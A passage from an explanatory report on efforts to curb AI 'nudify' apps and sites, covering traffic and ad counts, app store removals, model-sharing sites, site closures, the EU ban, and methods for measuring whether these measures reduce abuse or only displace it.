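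*‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos* (Murphy, 2023) reports the 2023 figure, which comes from Graphika. That figure counts people rather than visits, so comparing it with the 2025 figure does not show that traffic fell. The other two figures come from Indicator and are more comparable, but they may cover different sets of ten sites, and a list of the current top sites always leaves out those that have lost their users. The near-quadrupling therefore probably overstates the growth, but the error would have to be very large for traffic to have fallen.

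Clothoff's main web address had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. Traffic to the ten sites in that year's sample grew by only 4% over six months, so some of Clothoff's new visitors may have come from its competitors.

Mantzarlis and a co-author estimated in July 2025 that 85 nudify sites together took in up to $36 million a year. That is tiny next to the revenue of the companies that provide their hosting and logins, so losing these customers would cost a large provider very little. But it is enough money to make it worthwhile for the operators to set up a new web address whenever they lose one.

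### App stores

The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) searched Apple's and Google's app stores for apps made specifically to produce nudes, found none, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) found 64 apps that could undress women or put them in minimal clothing, with 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 in both.

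Both findings can be right. Most of the apps TTP describes are advertised as video generators, face-swap tools or ways to try on outfits. One of them, AI Dress Up, made a nude picture of a test figure, blurred it and warned of adult content, but included a "tap to view" button. A store that bans only apps advertised as nudifiers will miss an app like this. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could make fake nudes, according to Indicator. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not others.

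These apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue. Neither figure measures abuse, because many people surely downloaded a face-swap app to put themselves in a film scene. Both are also lifetime totals, so they would not fall even if people stopped using the apps to make nudes.

After TTP shared its list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. Some developers changed their apps instead. The Polish company behind AI Dress Up released an Android update with stricter checks on the uploaded photo and the result.

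In April, TTP searched the stores again, for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". The searches returned 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, of which roughly 40% could undress women, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Such apps were therefore still available after the removals. But the two searches used different methods, and neither tracked users, so they don't show whether people who lost an app in January found another, went to a website or stopped.

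### Advertising and the CrushAI lawsuit

In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a nudify app that had advertised on its platforms, and announced new technology to detect such ads. Indicator still found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram in the months after 10 September, bringing the number it had found in 2025 to more than 25,000.

The next audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), found 11,336 such ads between February and early September 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but only after many had reached users. More than half, 5,909, promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have caught these by checking ads against a list it already had, without better detection of new offenders. Meta replied that criminals keep changing their tactics to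 get around its moderation.

The monthly number of ads may have fallen, since 11,336 in about seven months is a lower rate than 25,000 in a year. But both counts are minimums that depend on how thoroughly Indicator searched. The lawsuit may have hurt CrushAI, but nudify tools in general were still advertised, and no published figure shows whether fewer people used them.

### Models that anyone can download

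Model-sharing sites offer versions of open-weight image generators that people have trained to draw one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 of these tagged "Celebrity" on the site Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads. About 14.5% of the tags on them included the word "sexy". Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

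Supply was partly concentrated. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, so a hosting site could have removed almost 3% of the collection by closing that account. But 1,397 users, almost half of all uploaders, had shared only one model each. In December 2024, the last month the study covered, users added almost 2,400 more models.

Civitai later tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. This probably made the models harder to find, but the study ended before the change, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure the effect. It also cannot show what people do with the copies they already have, which they could upload to another site.

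People who want to make abusive content could turn to Hugging Face. Its rules ban non-consensual sexual images, but AI Forensics found that only 3% of the small web apps it audited there checked their own output, according to The Next Web. Nudify sites also use open-weight models. A December 2026 audit by Mantzarlis and a colleague found at least two that sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If one of these sites is shut down, other sites can still use the model.

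### Closing and blocking sites

The clearest case of a service provider ending a major site is MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025. The closure took a large collection of videos offline, but other sites remained. In February and March 2026, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses and found 88 that hosted nonconsensual AI-made intimate images, including 38 dedicated to such images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that Cloudflare was their most common host.

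There is no comparable count from before the closure, so this one does not show whether MrDeepFakes users moved to the 38 sites. Some plausibly did, since users had earlier moved from Reddit to MrDeepFakes. The 4% rise in nudify traffic over the same summer does not show whether they moved either, because people used MrDeepFakes mainly to share videos, and nudify sites are for making pictures.

Taking down a site also leaves search results behind. Shultz and colleagues found results from removed domains for 26 members of the European Parliament. A victim's name could still appear next to the title of a deepfake that no longer exists. The researchers want search engines to delete all results for a domain automatically once authorities seize it.

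In November 2025, three nudify sites withdrew from Australia after an official warning. They had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025). The withdrawal made those sites less convenient to reach. To know whether Australians made fewer fake nudes, the regulator would also need data on visits to other nudify sites and on how many people hid their location to reach the original three.

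### The European ban

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, EU law has since 2 December 2026 banned the sale, launch or use in the EU of AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

The ban also covers services that don't call themselves nudifiers. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a provider may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such material. This could cover the face-swap and dress-up apps that the app stores' rules miss. How much it covers will depend partly on the Commission's guidelines, which are still a draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

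Nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the EU's ban, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The reporters also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly relied on checkboxes for users to confirm they had consent.

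That test avoided harming a real person, but a site could claim to have safeguards that apply only to real photographs. Mantzarlis therefore suggests letting regulators test with photographs that volunteers have donated for the purpose, or giving them a full view of how the sites process uploads.

The only one of the ten sites that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is consistent with a ban working best on operators within its jurisdiction, but one site is weak evidence. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

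It is too early to judge the ban by the sites' availability on its first day. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop nudify apps from spreading through their stores, search results and platforms. These companies have much more to lose from a European investigation than an anonymous operator abroad does.

### How to tell a fall from a move

The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, about 17% of their worldwide traffic. A two-thirds fall in EU visits in 2027 would not by itself show that the ban had worked, because users could have lost interest or moved to other tools.

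A comparison with similar countries that have no ban would deal with the first problem. Suppose monthly visits from the EU fall from 6 million to 2 million, while visits from the other countries rise from 6 million to 7 million. Without the ban, EU visits would probably have risen by a million too, so the estimated effect is

(2 − 6) − (7 − 6) = −5 million visits.

Researchers could then make the same comparison for all the alternatives users might turn to, such as smaller nudify sites. If monthly visits to these rose by 4 million in the EU and 1 million elsewhere, the ban moved about 3 million visits a month to them and stopped about 2 million.

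People who hide their location could distort the comparison. When someone in Berlin uses software that makes them appear to be in New York, the EU's count falls by one visit and the comparison group's rises by one. Both changes make the ban look more effective, even though the person is still using the same site. Researchers would need to check whether worldwide traffic also fell.

Evidence would be stronger if a measure started at different times in different places. If use fell in each country soon after the measure began there, an unrelated event would be a less likely explanation. The EU ban began everywhere on the same day, but enforcement may start at different times. When the ban began, Ireland's AI office was only five months old, and Poland's had opened in October. Researchers could record when each national authority first inspects or blocks a nudify site and compare use before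 and after. If a Polish order led a site to shut down everywhere, use would also fall in countries that had done nothing, which would make the effect look too small.

Search engines could run a cleaner test. Google, for example, could remove nudify sites from its results in randomly chosen regions first and in the rest two months later. Every region would eventually get the protection, and comparing the regions during the delay would show whether people who can't find these sites through search look for them in other ways.

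Traffic figures don't count people who run open-weight models at home. To detect abuse committed this way, researchers would have to survey possible victims, asking the same questions before and after the change. The questions should cover the past year, because the share of people who have ever been victims can hardly fall in the short term. If 2% of people had been victims in the past year, each survey would need about 11,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Comparing that fall with the trend in another country would take about twice as many people in each survey. Surveys of teenagers could be smaller if the abuse is as common among them as the Spanish figure suggests.
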